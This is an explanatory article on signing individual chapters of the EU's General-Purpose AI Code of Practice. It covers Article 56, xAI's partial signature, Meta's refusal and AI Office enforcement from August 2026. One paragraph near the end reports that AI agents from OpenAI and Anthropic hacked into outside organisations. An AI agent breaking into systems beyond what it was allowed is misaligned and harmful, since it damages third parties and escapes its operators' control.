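A provider signs the Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. It can sign all three chapters or only some of them. When the European Commission invited providers to sign in July 2025, it described a signature as a signal that the provider intends to follow the Code, so a Signatory still has to carry out the Measures.

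### What signing changes

Signing mainly affects how a provider proves that it complies with the AI Act. For Signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Under the Commission's guidance on signing, other providers must show compliance by other adequate means. They have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's.

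A company's web crawler might obey robots.txt but ignore other machine-readable signals. In its gap analysis, the company would then have to acknowledge that it departs from Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter and explain how else it finds out which rightsholders have reserved their rights. So companies that reject the Code are still likely to be measured against it, though they can argue that another method works equally well.

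Companies that don't sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models. The Commission says the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model throughout its life. That is reasonable, but a company deciding whether to sign will probably still see the extra requests as a disadvantage of not signing.

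The Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission's guidelines also rule out a presumption of conformity, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. But the AI Office may consider adherence when it monitors a provider, and may count it in the provider's favour when setting a fine.

Signing is also fairly low-risk. There is no deadline for signing, and a Signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office promised to treat Signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement all their commitments, such as the cybersecurity measures in the Safety and Security chapter. It will review the Code at least every two years and invite Signatories to sign any updated version.

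Providers can rely on the Code because the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission's opinion covered Articles 53 and 55.

### What the Act allows

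Article 56 of the Act, on codes of practice, provides for only one kind of partial adherence. Paragraph 7 allows providers of models without systemic risk to limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties, unless they explicitly declare an interest in joining the full code. It has no such option for providers of models with systemic risk, and it does not mention splitting the Article 53 duties, for example by accepting the transparency part and leaving out copyright.

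The Commission confirmed on 17 July 2025, the day it published the signature form, that companies could choose which chapters to adopt (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers told they can opt out*). Under the signing guidance, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance only "in that respect", meaning for the obligations that chapter covers.

The Act seems compatible with a systemic-risk provider signing only the Safety and Security chapter, though it does not expressly provide for this and the point is debatable. The Code is voluntary, and the Act has separate clauses on relying on a code for the duties in Article 53 and for those in Article 55, so a provider can use the second clause without the first. One could argue that providers of models with systemic risk must join the whole code or stay out of it, because paragraph 7 would be pointless if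 every provider could choose among chapters, but that paragraph does not forbid anything.

The text gives less support for separating the Transparency chapter from the Copyright chapter, because a single clause in Article 53 covers both, so the Commission's practice here depends more on its own guidance. The practice is still sensible, because signing one chapter does not help a provider with the duties in the other.

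The EU amended Article 56 in 2026 but left paragraph 7 unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced only paragraph 6, on the assessment of codes, and took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed together whether a code was adequate. Now the Commission does so, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. References to the AI Office already meant the Commission under the Act's definition, which is included in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, so the substantive change is that the Board no longer shares the decision. This could matter if a revised Code needs a new assessment.

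The new paragraph also drops the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" in the EU through an implementing act, so a chapter is less likely to come to apply to companies that have not signed it.

### Three cases

Suppose a small company sells access to a closed model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and signs only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. Article 56(7) describes this kind of partial adherence. The Transparency chapter covers Annex XI, Section 1, and Annex XII. Annex XI, Section 2, does not apply to the company, so the Transparency chapter covers all of its annex duties.

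Suppose the company also has a coding model and wants to sign the Safety and Security chapter only for that model. The signing guidance allows this if the company is neither developing a model with systemic risk nor intending to, and if it specifies which models it will cover. The company would write a Framework, produce a Model Report for the coding model, and keep the kind of documentation that Section 2 requires, but its other model would be unaffected.

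The Act does not require the company to do this extra work. The company has no Article 55 duties, so it could hardly breach that article by breaking a commitment in the safety chapter. It might sign to gain experience before building a larger model, or to reassure customers. If it later developed a model with systemic risk, Article 55 would apply to that model whether or not the company had named it.

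The third case is a provider of a model with systemic risk that omits one chapter. The consequences depend on the chapter:

- Without the Safety and Security chapter, Annex XI, Section 2, falls outside the Code, and so does everything in Article 55. The provider has to design its own risk management procedure and justify it to the AI Office.
- Without the Transparency chapter, Annex XI, Section 1, and Annex XII fall outside. The provider could still fill in the Model Documentation Form, which would make its gap analysis short. Its downstream customers would lose the 14-day commitment on extra information, but not their rights under the Act.
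- Without the Copyright chapter, no annex duty falls outside, because the annexes do not cover the copyright policy. The provider still needs a policy and must still respect reservations of rights. Rightsholders would lose its promise of a complaints channel.

Downstream customers can also report alleged infringements by model providers through a channel the AI Office opened in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

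| Provider | Chapters signed | Annex duties within the Code | Annex duties outside the Code | Other duties outside the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small provider | Transparency, Copyright | XI Section 1, XII | None | None |
| Small provider | All three, with safety for named models | XI Section 1, XII, and voluntarily XI Section 2 | None | None |
| Systemic-risk provider | Transparency, Copyright | XI Section 1, XII | XI Section 2 | Article 55 |
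| Systemic-risk provider | Copyright, Safety and Security | XI Section 2 | XI Section 1, XII | None |
| Systemic-risk provider | Transparency, Safety and Security | All | None | Copyright policy |
| xAI | Safety and Security | XI Section 2 | XI Section 1, XII | Copyright policy |

In every row, the provider must also publish the training summary, which no chapter covers.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It explained on the social network X that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an overreach, according to the Reuters journalist Chandni Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company did not respond when Reuters asked whether it would sign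 the other two chapters.

The announcement, as Shah quotes it, does not identify any particular Measure, and it mixes objections to the Code with objections to the Act. By not signing, xAI avoids committing to the Code's methods, but it keeps its duties under the Act. For example, it still needs a copyright policy, and it now has to convince the AI Office that the policy is adequate without relying on the Code.

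The European Commission accepted the partial signature. On its list of signatories as of 9 September 2026, xAI appears in a separate sentence below the other names. According to the entry, xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, but the entry was still in xAI's name. If SpaceX began placing the models on the EU market, it would presumably have to sign too.

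Meta refused to sign any of the Code, objecting that it created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act, as Shah also reports. Meta therefore has to demonstrate compliance by other means for every duty that applies to it. For a model with systemic risk, its full gap analysis would cover all 40 Measures, whereas xAI's would cover only the 8 in the Transparency and Copyright chapters.

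The other 21 names on the list include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. The list specifies a chapter only for xAI, so it doesn't show whether any of the smaller companies volunteered for the Safety and Security chapter.

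### Arguments about separate signatures

xAI's statement contains the simplest argument for separate signatures, which is that a company can support the safety rules and still object to the rest. The Commission's guidance lets it act on that view at a limited cost. If the Commission had insisted on all three chapters, xAI might have signed none, and the AI Office would have lost its commitment to the safety procedures in order to make a point about copyright. Chapters with different authors and subjects are also easier to accept or reject separately than parts of a single argument would be.

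Paragraph 7 is the main legal argument against signing only some chapters. Doing so may also be unfair, since a company can adopt the chapter that suits it while competitors take on all three. Rightsholders have particular reason to be unhappy, because they took part in drafting the Copyright chapter and a large developer can decline it while still receiving credit for signing the safety chapter.

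How much selective signing matters depends on what the AI Office accepts in place of the unsigned chapters. If it demands equally good measures from companies that opt out, they gain little besides freedom over the method. If it accepts vague assurances, the companies that signed every chapter will have taken on extra work for nothing. The Commission's promise of closer questioning helps only if it follows through.

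### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and may use these formal powers when discussions are not enough.

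According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler concludes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, opting out of a chapter would not let a company avoid its subject.

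Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Not every such developer received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

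The more than 30 companies in the second group had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Neither criterion depends on whether a company had signed the Copyright chapter, so a company that had signed all three chapters could have received a request if it had not published its summary.

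Companies that sign the whole Code can still face safety questions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed every chapter, yet the AI Office sent them requests after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. The Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

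As of early December 2026, no publicly known enforcement action under the Act had depended on a company's failure to sign a particular chapter. Virkkunen did not say which companies received the August requests, so it is unclear whether xAI was among them. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with Grok. The investigation was under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so the chapters that xAI signed were not at issue.
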